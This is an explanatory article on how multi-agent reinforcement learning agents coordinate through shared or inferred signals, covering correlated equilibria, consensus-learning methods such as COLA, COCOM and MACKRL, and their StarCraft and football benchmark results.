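# Emergent coordination and collusion among learning agents that share inferred signals

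## Learning agents, partial views and shared signals

Emergent coordination is joint behaviour that several learning agents develop without being programmed to. A learning agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions, and adjusts its choices according to a numerical score. Researchers study groups of these agents in games and in simulated traffic and markets. The agents often observe different things, since each robot has its own camera and each seller its own accounts, and they may have no way to send each other messages. They can still act jointly if they can all base their actions on the same thing, called a shared signal. The signal may be given to the agents, or each agent may infer it from its own observations. A shared signal can help a team of robots divide up a task, or help two sellers keep prices high at their customers' expense.

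### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into an action, or into a probability for each action. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total future reward. Later rewards usually count for less, with each step of delay multiplying a reward's weight by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

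The best-known method is Q-learning, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses as the basis for most of the team methods in that text. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of them the reward it can expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Having received reward r and arrived in a new state s′, it corrects the entry:

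Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate, based on the last step, and the old one, and α is the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. For a single agent that sees the whole state, the estimates converge under mild conditions on exploration and α. In large problems, a neural network replaces the table.

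A second learner removes that guarantee. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an agent can correctly treat the others as part of its environment only while they hold their policies fixed. If they are learning too, each agent's environment changes while that agent is learning.

### One reward or several

The standard model of a team with partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. No agent sees the state directly. At every step, each agent receives its own observation, which may be noisy or incomplete, and all agents choose actions at the same time. The current state and the combination of actions determine the probabilities of the next state and a single reward that the whole team shares.

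Because one observation rarely settles what is going on, each agent's policy depends on its history hᵢ, the record of what it has seen and done so far. A joint policy gives the probability of every combination of the agents' actions. In a Dec-POMDP it has to be a product of the separate policies:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | h₁, …, hₙ) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Once the histories are given, then, the agents' choices are independent of one another. Much of what follows turns on this restriction.

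Partial views also make the problem hard. By Amato's formula, two agents with two actions and two possible observations each have 2³¹ (about two billion) deterministic policies over five steps, and the pair has more than four billion billion joint policies. If every agent saw the full state, the team could compute one best plan and give each member its part. Even then a difficulty would remain, because several plans may be equally good. Garrido-Merchán notes that treating a team as a single planner preserves the best achievable reward but loses information about which of the best joint actions each agent will pick.

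Other models give each agent its own reward. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) classifies games by their reward functions. In a cooperative game, all agents have the same reward. In an adversarial game, often modelled as zero-sum, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two sellers in one market both profit from high prices, but each also profits from undercutting the other. States, observations and actions work as they do in the Dec-POMDP, which is the special case where all agents share one reward.

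### Training together, acting apart

Researchers commonly lift the product restriction while the agents learn. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the agents share information during training, and afterwards each acts only on its own observations. The shared information can include other agents' observations and policies, or the true state of the simulator. Amato calls this the most common approach, says that nobody has formally defined it, and traces it to the team theory of the 1950s, in which analysts worked out a solution for a whole team and assigned each member a part.

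Value decomposition networks are a simple example. Each agent has its own Q-network, which takes in only that agent's observations. During training, the method adds up the agents' Q-values and adjusts all the networks until the sum predicts the team's reward. After training, each agent takes the action its own network rates highest, without using the sum. Other methods train a central critic, a network that takes in every agent's observations and actions and estimates their joint value. The critic's estimates guide changes to the agents' policies during training, and the agents then act without the critic.

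Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Consensus Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the global state can guide all agents alike during training, but that this common guidance is missing when they act. They write that the agents then "lack the desire to cooperate", which seems too strong. Trained agents keep the joint habits they learned, so a team that has learned "the left robot always goes first" can keep doing so without guidance. But the agents do lose guidance that responds to the situation in front of them.

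Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning*, describe how agents often have to ignore useful information in their own observations, because acting on it would make them harder for their teammates to predict. For example, a football player who alone sees an opening may do better to stay where teammates expect them to be.

### Two cars at a junction

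*Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2019) uses a minimal example to show what independent agents cannot do. Two cars, A and B, reach a junction together, and each can go or stop. The desired pattern is that exactly one car goes each time, and each car goes half the time.

Suppose car A goes with probability p and car B independently goes with probability q. The cars must never both go, so pq = 0 and one of them never goes. They must also never both stop, so (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0 and the other always goes. Independent drivers can therefore guarantee that exactly one car goes only if it is the same car every time. If each driver tosses a private fair coin instead, the cars collide a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter.

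Roth (2017), in *Correlated Equilibria*, assigns payoffs to the junction. A driver who goes while the other stops gets 1, a driver who stops gets 0, and both get −100 if both go. This is a mixed-motive game because both drivers want to avoid a crash, but each wants to be the one who goes. It has three Nash equilibria, which are sets of independent policies where no agent gains by changing only its own policy. In two, one driver always goes and the other always stops. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/101, so both stop about 98 per cent of the time and each gets 0 on average.

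A traffic light does better. It shows green to one road and red to the other, with each road getting green half the time. Nobody crashes, and each driver earns ½ on average. The drivers also have reason to obey, because each can infer from the light what the other will do. A driver who sees red knows that the other has green and will go, so going would mean a crash and a loss of 100. If the light is green, the other driver will stop, and stopping too would forgo a payoff of 1.

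This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and recommends to each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if each agent does best by following its recommendation, given that the others follow theirs. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, write the condition as a set of linear inequalities. With p now standing for the device's distribution and uᵢ for agent i's payoff, every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative bᵢ must satisfy:

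Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. Every Nash equilibrium meets the condition, as the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

A common signal alone does not make a pattern stable. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets 0. If both players see the same coin toss and use it to decide who defects, each averages 3, which is more than they get from mutual cooperation. But the player chosen to cooperate would get 1 instead of 0 by defecting, so the arrangement is unstable unless that player has some other reason to cooperate.

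One driver's recommendation also doesn't have to reveal the other's. Serna (2026), in *Some solution concepts for strategic games*, uses a milder junction, where both drivers get 4 if both stop and 0 if both go, and a driver who goes while the other stops gets 5 against the other's 1. A fair traffic light gives each driver 3 on average. A device that chooses each of the three crash-free outcomes a third of the time, including the one where both stop, and tells each driver only their own part gives each about 3.33. A driver told to stop cannot be sure that the other is going, but would gain nothing on average by going instead.

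Taking turns has no value in itself for a pure team. Amato notes that a Dec-POMDP always has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, and "A always goes" earns a common reward as well as alternation does. Alternation matters when the drivers have separate rewards, or when an opponent could exploit a predictable team. A team more often needs a signal about the situation, so that all its members switch plans at the same time.

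### Where a shared signal can come from

Chen and colleagues sample a random signal at the start of each episode and show it to every agent. The signal carries no information about the state, so it can only help the agents choose among joint actions. They may also learn to ignore it as noise. Agents don't need a live broadcast if they receive the same random seed in advance, since each can then generate the same sequence of draws.

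Agents can also coordinate using a public feature of the environment. Two drivers who both see that A arrived first can use that fact, provided each knows that the other sees it too. The strongest form of such shared knowledge is common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues derive common knowledge from the agents' fields of view. Two agents that see each other, and know how far each can see, have common knowledge of both their positions. A third agent that watches from outside their view has no common knowledge with them, however much it sees. If the sensors are noisy, the agents have only beliefs about what is common knowledge, and those beliefs can differ.

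Agents can also send messages, which is the most flexible arrangement. Chen and colleagues note that the sender must send something meaningful, and the receiver must pick it out from whatever else arrives on the channel and interpret it correctly. Agents without a channel can communicate implicitly by watching one another's actions. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that this usually takes several steps and is hard to learn, so it is poorly suited to two cars already at the junction.

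Finally, each agent can infer the signal for itself. Suppose each car's camera covers a different part of the junction, and either view shows which road has the longer queue. If both cars conclude "north", and both have learned that the longer queue goes first, exactly one of them goes, without either sending or receiving anything. This is consistent with the proof about p and q, because the cars still choose independently given what each sees. Their choices can still be correlated because what they see depends on the same junction. COLA, the method of Xu and colleagues, trains a network to put different agents' observations of the same moment into the same class, which each agent then uses as an extra input.

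What follows focuses on inferred signals and uses the other sources for comparison. An agent infers the class only from what it already observes, so the class gives it no new information, and any benefit must come from making the agents' behaviour easier to align. No step during execution checks that the agents infer the same class, so if one car misjudges the queues, both may go or both may wait. An inferred signal is also harder for an outsider to find than a traffic light or a message, because it exists only as a computation inside each agent.

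### Terms and test environments

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together when each agent's best action depends on what the others do. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate that a group has settled on, such as driving on the left. Collusion is coordination that benefits some agents but harms others, or the system's intended goal, relative to a stated baseline. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes collusion, which is cooperation where people want the agents to compete, as in a market, from miscoordination among agents with the same goal and from conflict among agents with different goals, which are both failures to cooperate.

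Most of the experiments use one of six environments:

- Particle worlds are simple simulated spaces in which a few moving points carry out tasks such as cornering a prey.
- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) stages small battles from the video game StarCraft II, with each agent controlling one unit and seeing only what is near it.
- Google Research Football is a simulated football game, which researchers often cut down to short attacking scenarios.
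- Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a limited number of hints.
- In the simulated fishery, several agents harvest one stock of fish, which recovers only if they leave enough behind.
- In the two-seller market, two programs repeatedly set prices for competing products, and researchers compare their profits with the competitive and the monopoly level.

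## How agents learn to infer the same signal

COLA, short for consensus learning, builds on the computer vision idea that a good recognition system should give the same label to photographs of one building taken from different streets. Xu and colleagues treat the agents' observations at any moment as different views of one underlying state, which should all get the same class. This class is a learned consensus, a shared signal that each agent computes from its own observation with a network trained to make the agents' answers match.

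Nobody labels the classes or decides what they mean. The designer chooses only how many there are, a number written K.

### Student and teacher

COLA's training procedure comes from DINO, a method for learning from unlabelled images that Caron and colleagues published in 2021. DINO alters an image in two ways and trains a student network, which sees one version, to predict a teacher network's output for the other. In COLA, each agent sees only its own part of the state, and these partial views take the place of the altered images.

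Both networks have the same simple architecture. Each takes in one observation o and returns K numbers, one per class, written Tₖ(o) for the teacher and Sₖ(o) for the student. A softmax function turns the numbers into probabilities, here pₖ for the teacher and qₖ for the student:

pₖ(o) = exp[(Tₖ(o) − λₖ) / 0.04] / Σ exp[(Tₘ(o) − λₘ) / 0.04]

qₖ(o) = exp[Sₖ(o) / 0.1] / Σ exp[Sₘ(o) / 0.1]

The sums run over all K classes m. The divisors 0.04 and 0.1 are the teacher and student temperatures that Xu and colleagues used. A lower temperature puts more probability on the class with the largest output, so the same differences between outputs give a more confident prediction from the teacher than from the student. The centre, λ, is a running average of the teacher's recent outputs.

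The student then learns by reducing a loss:

L = − Σ pₖ(oᵢ) log qₖ(oⱼ)

where the sum covers every class k and every ordered pair of different agents i and j. Each pair contributes a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities for agent j's observation equal the teacher's probabilities for agent i's. The teacher has no loss of its own. At each update its weights keep 99.6 per cent of their old value and take the rest from the student, so the teacher is a slow-moving average of past students and gives the current one a fairly steady target.

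Computing the loss takes the observations of all the agents, which are available during training. Acting takes only the student and one observation:

cᵢ = argmaxₖ qₖ(oᵢ)

Agent i's class cᵢ is simply the one to which the student gives the highest probability.

### Two cars and three classes

This example uses the two cars at the junction again, with K = 3 and made-up outputs for a single moment. The centre is currently (0.28, 0.16, 0.10).

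| Network and view | Raw outputs | After centring and temperature | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, car A's view | 0.30, 0.22, 0.10 | 0.5, 1.5, 0.0 | 0.23, 0.63, 0.14 |
| Student, car B's view | 0.10, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 |
| Teacher, car B's view | 0.26, 0.20, 0.12 | −0.5, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.12, 0.55, 0.33 |
| Student, car A's view | 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |

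The top two rows form one pair, with a cross-entropy of −(0.23 log 0.31 + 0.63 log 0.51 + 0.14 log 0.19), or about 0.94. The bottom two rows give about 1.00, so the loss for this moment is 1.94. If the student's outputs for classes 1 and 2 on car B's view had been swapped, the first cross-entropy would have been 1.13. Reducing the loss moves the student's output for class 2 on car B's view up from 0.51 toward the teacher's 0.63 and lowers its outputs for the other two classes.

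If the cars had to act now, the student would put both views in class 2, and each car would add the list (0, 1, 0) to its other inputs. Class 2 will come to mean something, such as "the northern queue goes first", only if the cars' policies learn to respond to it in matching ways. The agreement is also fragile. If the student's output for class 1 on car B's view had been 0.16 instead of 0.10, car B would have inferred class 1, and neither car could have noticed the mismatch.

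### Why agreement is not enough

The loss rewards the networks for agreeing at each moment, but not for giving different answers at different moments. If both networks put every observation in class 1 with certainty, every pair matches and the loss is zero, its minimum. Researchers call this failure collapse, and it makes the signal useless because the cars cannot use a class that never changes to decide when to switch plans.

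Many earlier methods prevented collapse by training on pairs that should not match and pushing their outputs apart. Xu and colleagues avoid this approach because it needs large batches or carefully chosen mismatched pairs, which makes it hard to use directly in reinforcement learning. COLA instead relies on centring, which subtracts the teacher's average output (the centre). If the teacher outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) for every observation, the centre soon becomes the same. Subtracting it leaves three zeros, which give each class a probability of one third, so a class can only stand out when its output is above its own average.

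The worked example has a milder case of this. Without centring, the teacher would have given class 1 a probability of 0.88 on car A's view, because class 1 has the largest raw output. But class 1 has a high output on average. With centring, class 2 gets a higher probability than class 1 because its output is further above its own average.

Centring alone would allow another kind of collapse, in which every class gets probability one third for every observation. The teacher's low temperature works against this by turning small differences between observations into clear preferences, which the student learns to copy. An output only 0.04 above its average multiplies the odds of its class by 2.7, and an output 0.12 above multiplies them by 20.

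The classes may still not be useful for the task, because agents can satisfy the loss with anything that varies and that every agent can work out from its own view. Examples include the time since the start of the episode and, if every agent can see it, the number of surviving teammates.

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for using classes instead of a continuous signal. Agents' continuous outputs would always differ slightly, so the agents would never receive quite the same signal. The policies also have to learn while the signal is still changing, and a small set of discrete values makes that easier. Sorting observations into classes removes small differences, except near the boundary between two classes, where a small difference can put agents in different classes.

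### From the class to an action

COLA can be added to most methods that train agents together and let them act separately. Each agent's network receives the class alongside the agent's observation, as a list with a 1 in the place of the inferred class and 0 elsewhere. If K is large, an extra layer compresses the list. In a value-decomposition method the reinforcement-learning loss becomes:

[ r + γ max Q̂(h′, c′, a′) − Q(h, c, a) ]²

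Here Q is the team's combined estimate, Q̂ is an older copy of it used as a stable target, and h, c and a stand for all the agents' histories, classes and actions. This loss differs from the ordinary one only in including c.

Gradients from this loss do not pass through the class to the student network, so reward never directly shapes what the classes represent. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage because the part of the system that learns from reward hardly grows, so they can attribute any improvement to the signal rather than to a larger network. The drawback is that nothing steers the classes towards distinctions that matter for the task.

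In the StarCraft experiments, agents move, so their viewpoints keep changing and a single observation may reveal little about the state. In the value-decomposition version, Xu and colleagues therefore give the student a summary of the agent's whole history, taken from the memory of the agent's own Q-network. This did slightly better than using the latest observation alone. They also leave dead agents out of the consensus training, because SMAC fills a dead unit's observation with zeros whatever the state. Training on these observations would push the student to put very different states in the same class.

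### The 2022 experiments

Xu and colleagues added COLA to several existing algorithms and compared the modified versions with the originals. They report learning curves but no table of final scores, so the direction of an effect is easier to see than its size.

In the particle worlds, the researchers used MADDPG, a central-critic method for continuous actions, with K = 4, five random seeds and episodes of 100 steps. In one task, three predators chase a faster prey around obstacles. In another, agents must spread out to cover several targets without colliding. In the third, Cooperative Pantomime, which the researchers designed, each of two agents has a target that only the other can see. The agents cannot send messages, so each must infer where to go from the other's movements. COLA improved on plain MADDPG in all three tasks.

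Xu and colleagues used QMIX for StarCraft. It resembles the value-decomposition networks described earlier, but instead of summing the agents' Q-values, it combines them using another network that takes the global state as input during training. They set K to 4 on easy maps and 32 on harder ones, and also ran four more elaborate value-decomposition methods: MAVEN, ROMA, Weighted QMIX and RODE. They tested all methods on the same version of StarCraft, which was harder than the one used in many other papers. COLA with QMIX beat plain QMIX and the other methods on the maps 5m_vs_6m and 27m_vs_30m, where teams of identical marines face slightly larger enemy teams. The gain was slight on easy maps.

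COLA was tested in three football scenarios with K = 32: two easy ones near the opponents' goal and a harder one that starts from a corner kick. Players got extra reward when the ball came near the goal, and the episode ended when it entered their own half, which made the scenarios easier to learn. COLA did best in almost all of them, most clearly in the corner-kick scenario. Each player's observations include the relative positions of all the others, so little is hidden from any of them, and these gains are weak evidence about agents whose views really differ.

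A smaller test in the appendix isolates the effect better. Xu and colleagues removed the global state from training on MMM2, a difficult StarCraft map with a mixed team of marines, marauders and a medical unit. Plain value-decomposition networks failed to solve the map, and so did a version of QMIX that received only the agents' combined observations. Value decomposition with COLA did much better than either. On another map, 2c_vs_64zg, where two units face 64 enemies, COLA added little, and the version of QMIX without the global state did very well. Xu and colleagues explain that each agent on that map needs to attend only to the enemies in front of it.

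The best number of classes also depended on the map. On the easy map 3s5z, 32 classes was the worst setting, and agents learned faster with small numbers. On MMM2, 16 or 32 classes clearly beat smaller numbers. This may be because a hard battle has more situations worth distinguishing, while extra classes on an easy map only give the agents more ways to disagree and leave fewer examples of each class to learn from. The number of classes, COLA's main setting, therefore varied with the difficulty of the map, while the competing methods used the settings from their published code, so some of COLA's lead may come from this difference.

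To see what the classes represented, Xu and colleagues plotted states from MMM2 and coloured each by the class that the agents inferred. States in the same class tended to lie close together and to have similar values, measured both by the network's estimates and by the rewards the team later earned. The agents also used different tactics under different classes. The consensus network was not given the global state in training, so its classes reflect more than the details of one agent's view. Some of the match with value is to be expected, though, when the network takes an agent's memory as input, because reinforcement learning has already shaped that memory to predict reward. The battle also usually runs the same way, so its stage predicts value too.

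### What SMAC can test

The 2022 scores are now mainly of historical interest because SMAC turned out to be a weak test of coordination. By the end of that year, other researchers had reported near-perfect win rates on most of its maps. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) then showed that agents could win many of the battles without observing them.

"Open-loop" agents received only their own identity and the current time step. Such an agent can learn a schedule, such as moving left for ten steps and then attacking, but cannot react to anything. With MAPPO, another central-critic method, open-loop agents matched normal agents on four maps, including 3s5z and 1c3s5z. With QMIX, they did well on MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m, although normal agents were much better on some of the harder maps. Open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on only four maps in the whole benchmark, including 5m_vs_6m.

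Ellis and colleagues also hid every feature of the state and the observations, and trained a network to predict QMIX's joint Q-values from what remained, essentially the time step. The error peaked at about 15 per cent of the average Q-value and was between 5 and 10 per cent for most of the episode. SMAC battles always start with the same units in the same places, so they tend to unfold in the same way.

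Several of these maps also appear in the COLA experiments. A signal that agents infer from their observations can hardly be essential on 3s5z, where they don't need observations at all. The gain on 5m_vs_6m is the most informative of the StarCraft results, because agents there have to react to what they see. On MMM2, the classes could match the value of the state simply by tracking time. A comparison with agents that receive a clock instead of the class would have settled the question, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

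In SMAC, most of what matters is also visible to every agent, because the units have wide fields of view and start close together. According to Ellis and colleagues, partial observability is meaningful only if one agent sees something that matters for another's decisions and that the other neither knows nor can infer. A consensus network can easily match views that overlap this much, but the agents have little need for it.

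SMACv2, the replacement benchmark by Ellis and colleagues, changes three things. It draws the types of unit on each team at random for every battle. It also randomises the starting positions, so that either the two armies mirror each other across the map or the enemy surrounds the agents' team. Finally, it gives each type of unit its true sight and attack range from the game, with a minimum attack range, whereas SMAC gave every type the same values. The open-loop agents could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. After ten million steps, QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles against equal armies and very few against larger ones.

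In an optional extension, the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range, but in the recommended setting no other agent can see that enemy for the rest of the battle. Both QMIX and MAPPO struggled to reach even modest win rates, though in some cases they came close to solving the same task when all agents could see all enemies. This setting directly challenges COLA's premise, because two agents looking at the same spot may have nothing in common to agree on if only one of them can see the enemy there.

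### A newer test of COLA

A separate group has since run COLA on SMACv2. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called LMAC, in which a language model writes the code that decides what agents tell one another. They compared it with ten other methods over five seeds, including COLA. These are the average win rates, in per cent, after three million steps in battles of five against five:

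| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| QMIX, agents see the true state | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |
| QMIX, agents share all observations | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| COLA | 10.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |

The columns are named after the three armies in StarCraft. COLA did worst of all the methods on all three, far below QMIX, the algorithm it is meant to improve. Its Terran result also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.5 points.

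These figures are bad for COLA, but they don't isolate the effect of the consensus signal. Bae and colleagues ran COLA with its original code and default settings but took QMIX from a different software package, so the gap also reflects differences between the two implementations, one of which had never been tuned for this benchmark. If the classes were merely uninformative, the agents should be able to learn to ignore them and perform about as well as QMIX. A win rate close to zero suggests that something prevented learning altogether. The cause could be mismatched settings or the signal itself, which keeps changing during training and may have been much less stable once every battle started differently. Extra input can do damage over a short training run, since QMIX agents that received all their teammates' observations also did far worse than plain QMIX.

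In the second row of the table, agents see the true state while acting, which gives them both a perfect shared signal and new information. This access raised QMIX's win rate by only 3 to 8 percentage points. LMAC did slightly better than that, so the true state is not a strict upper limit. But on these maps, agents that infer a rough version of the state from their own views probably have little to gain.

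A comparison that uses more of the original maps comes from the paper on COCOM, a later method. Four of its five authors also worked on COLA, so the results are not an independent replication. Outside evidence for the general idea comes mainly from groups that built their own versions of it.

### Consensus over time

HC-MARL is one of these versions, and as in COLA, its agents exchange nothing while acting. *Hierarchical Consensus-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Cooperation Tasks* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of student and teacher but trains several layers of consensus. The lowest layer classifies a single observation, which can show where the other robots are. Higher layers classify sets of past observations, which can also show how fast the robots are moving. An attention mechanism, a network component that learns how much weight to give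 each input, combines the layers' classes into one signal for the robot's policy. A robot about to crash can then rely on the lowest layer, and one taking part in a long search can rely more on the higher layers.

Feng and colleagues tested this on simulated robots in groups of three, five and ten, using MAPPO as the underlying method and five seeds. The robots had to catch a prey, gather in one place, or navigate past obstacles to a target. HC-MARL needed the fewest steps on average in all nine combinations of task and group size, but the margins varied widely. Ten robots finished the navigation task in 700 steps, against 960 for MAPPO and 890 for a related method, HAPPO. Three robots gathered in 550 steps, against 575 for MAPPO. Both figures had a standard error of 25, so the difference could easily be chance. On small physical robots, which got their positions from an external motion-capture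 system, HC-MARL caught the prey in 16 per cent fewer steps than MAPPO.

Feng and colleagues also ran a control that the COLA paper lacks. They used only one class, which makes the signal constant and therefore uninformative, and left the rest of the system unchanged. This was the worst setting in the gathering task. Four classes worked best for three and five robots, and eight worked best for ten, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that harder tasks need more classes. So the classes help here beyond the effect of adding more network. It is less clear that agreement is the reason, because each robot's policy otherwise depends only on its current observation, and the higher layers also give it a memory. Five layers did better than one, but giving each robot a private memory might have helped as well.

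### Consensus alongside messages

*Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Consensus Generation* (Li, Lou and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents COCOM, which uses messages to supply information missing from an agent's local view. The paper argues that comparing agents in pairs, as COLA does, makes collapse likely, so COCOM gives them a common target instead. During training, one network compresses the full state and all the agents' actions into a short list of numbers, called the global consensus. A second network has to reconstruct the state and actions from that list. This penalizes collapse directly, because reconstruction would be impossible from a constant list. Each agent's own network then learns to predict the global consensus from that agent's history. The signal is continuous, so it carries more detail than classes do but loses the exact match between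 agents that classes allow.

Each agent also composes a message from its history and its consensus. Training discourages messages that repeat the consensus and favours those that make the receiving teammates' actions less uncertain. A gate controls whether the agent sends its message at each step. It learns to open when the message would raise the value of the teammates' chosen actions by more than a set threshold. When all the gates are shut, the agents act only on their observations and their consensus.

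Li and colleagues show why this can be necessary with a task called Hallway. Three agents start at random points in corridors that are two, six and ten positions long, and each sees only its own position. The team earns a reward only if all three reach the exit at the same moment, and the episode ends as soon as any one of them gets there. COLA did poorly because its agents could agree to head for the exit but could not learn from their own positions how far the others had to go. In one episode that Li and colleagues examined, COCOM's agents moved towards the exit without communicating, exchanged messages only when they were close to it, and then stepped out together.

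In two StarCraft scenarios, where agents can see some of their teammates, COCOM sent fewer messages than two other methods that also filter communication. It sent more in Hallway, where the agents needed them. This suggests that agents infer what their views have in common and communicate the rest. COCOM can therefore run without messages only on tasks where local views are enough.

Agents can also use messages to compare their inferred signals and decide whose advice to take. In *CCKS* (Zu, Lv and colleagues, 2026), each agent broadcasts its observation and its consensus to the others during training and play. Experienced agents reply with the probabilities they would give to each action, and the receiver gives more weight to advisers whose consensus is close to its own, since they probably face a similar situation. Removing the consensus model lowered the win rate slightly and made it less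 steady. But this test used 2s3z, one of the maps that open-loop agents can win without observing anything, so the result is weak evidence of how much the agents gained from sharing a view.

### One consensus for all agents

CMAT, the most recent of these designs, drops separate inference altogether. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, assume that a central controller can see every agent's observation while the team is acting. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, combines the observations and refines them over several steps into a single list of numbers, the consensus c. All agents then choose their actions at the same time. With O for the full set of observations, their joint policy is:

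π(a₁, …, aₙ | O) = π₁(a₁ | O, c) × … × πₙ(aₙ | O, c)

The agents' choices are still independent given O and c, as in a Dec-POMDP. But they all depend on the same c, which the system computes only once, so no agent can infer a different one.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a game of two agents and two actions. The team gets 100 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A, −100 if agent 1 chooses B while agent 2 chooses A, and 0 if agent 1 chooses A while agent 2 chooses B. Agents that learn separately tend to settle on A, because when agent 1 first tries B, agent 2 usually chooses A and the team gets −100. In CMAT, agent 1 learns that B is bad under one particular consensus, so in principle it can still choose B under another. The system can then learn to produce a consensus under which both choose B.

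In tests on nine scenarios from StarCraft, football and simulated robot control, CMAT did best in most. After a further round of training it led in all nine, although that round gave it a head start over the other methods. These results show how much a common plan can help when agents are guaranteed to share one. They don't show that separate agents can infer such a plan, because CMAT needs a central controller that receives the agents' observations. Zhao and colleagues intend it for systems that already work this way, such as taxis or warehouse robots dispatched by a single operator.

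## How closely agents with different views can agree

In CMAT, a central controller computes one consensus for all agents. Agents that infer a signal separately can be certain they match only if the signal depends solely on facts that each agent can recover from its own view. Noise usually prevents this, so it matters how often the agents agree and how much they agree on.

### When two agents can be certain

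Schroeder de Witt and colleagues derive exact common knowledge from the agents' fields of view, which every agent must know. They also assume that an agent sees an object perfectly or not at all, and that whether it sees the object depends only on the agent and the object, for example on the distance between them.

Suppose robots A and B can see a crate and each other. A can measure the distance from B to the crate and conclude that B sees it, and B can do the same for A. Each can also follow the other's reasoning, because it sees everything the other relied on. So A knows that B sees the crate, B knows that A knows this, and so on indefinitely. If A could not see B, A would not know whether B sees the crate, so the crate's position would not be common knowledge even though both robots see it.

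Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that if all members of a group see one another, they have common knowledge of every object they all see. If any member cannot see another, the group as a whole has no common knowledge, although a pair within it may still have a lot of it. The rule requires exact observations, because if one agent's sensor is noisy, the others cannot work out what it saw.

### Choosing joint actions from common knowledge

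MACKRL (multi-agent common knowledge reinforcement learning), the method that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built on this idea, lets agents choose a joint action without exchanging messages. It relies on a common-knowledge function I, which takes one agent's history and returns the part that the whole group shares. With ξ for the data that all agents received in advance, any two members i and j get the same common history g:

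g = I(hᵢ, ξ) = I(hⱼ, ξ)

The designers fix this function beforehand. The data ξ include a random seed. Each agent feeds g into its own copy of the group's policy, gets the same probabilities for the joint actions as its partners, and uses the seed to draw the same joint action. It then carries out its own part of that action. The agents' actions can therefore be correlated even given their histories, which is impossible without a seed.

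Small groups tend to share more than large ones, so MACKRL arranges its policies in a tree with three levels:

- The pair selector divides the team into pairs, using only what all the agents commonly know.
- A pair controller uses the pair's common knowledge either to choose a joint action for both agents or to delegate the choice.
- If it delegates, each agent's individual controller chooses an action from that agent's full history.

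For a pair of agents with common history g, the probability of a joint action is:

π(a₁, a₂) = π₁₂(a₁, a₂ | g) + π₁₂(delegate | g) × π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂)

The first term covers the cases where the pair chooses its actions jointly. The second covers the cases where each agent uses what only it has seen, which makes that agent harder for its partner to predict. A central critic guides the training of the whole tree. After training, every controller takes its most probable action, so the agents no longer need the seed. Eleven agents can form pairs in 10,395 ways, with one agent left over, but restricting the selector to a random subset of these pairings lowered performance only modestly.

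The first test was a one-step game for two agents, in which a coin toss selects one of two payoff tables. Sometimes a bit visible to both agents indicates that they can both see which table is in play. Otherwise, whether one agent sees the table is independent of whether the other does. Each agent saw the table 75 per cent of the time overall, and the researchers varied how many of those sightings were common knowledge. When none were, MACKRL did as well as independent learners. When all were, it matched a central controller with access to both agents' observations. In between, it almost always beat both the independent learners and agents that used only common knowledge, but it did not beat the central controller.

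The researchers then flipped each agent's copy of the visible bit with probability p. Each agent now has only its own belief about what the pair commonly knows, a condition Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call probabilistic common knowledge. As a result, the two may compute different probabilities for the same joint actions.

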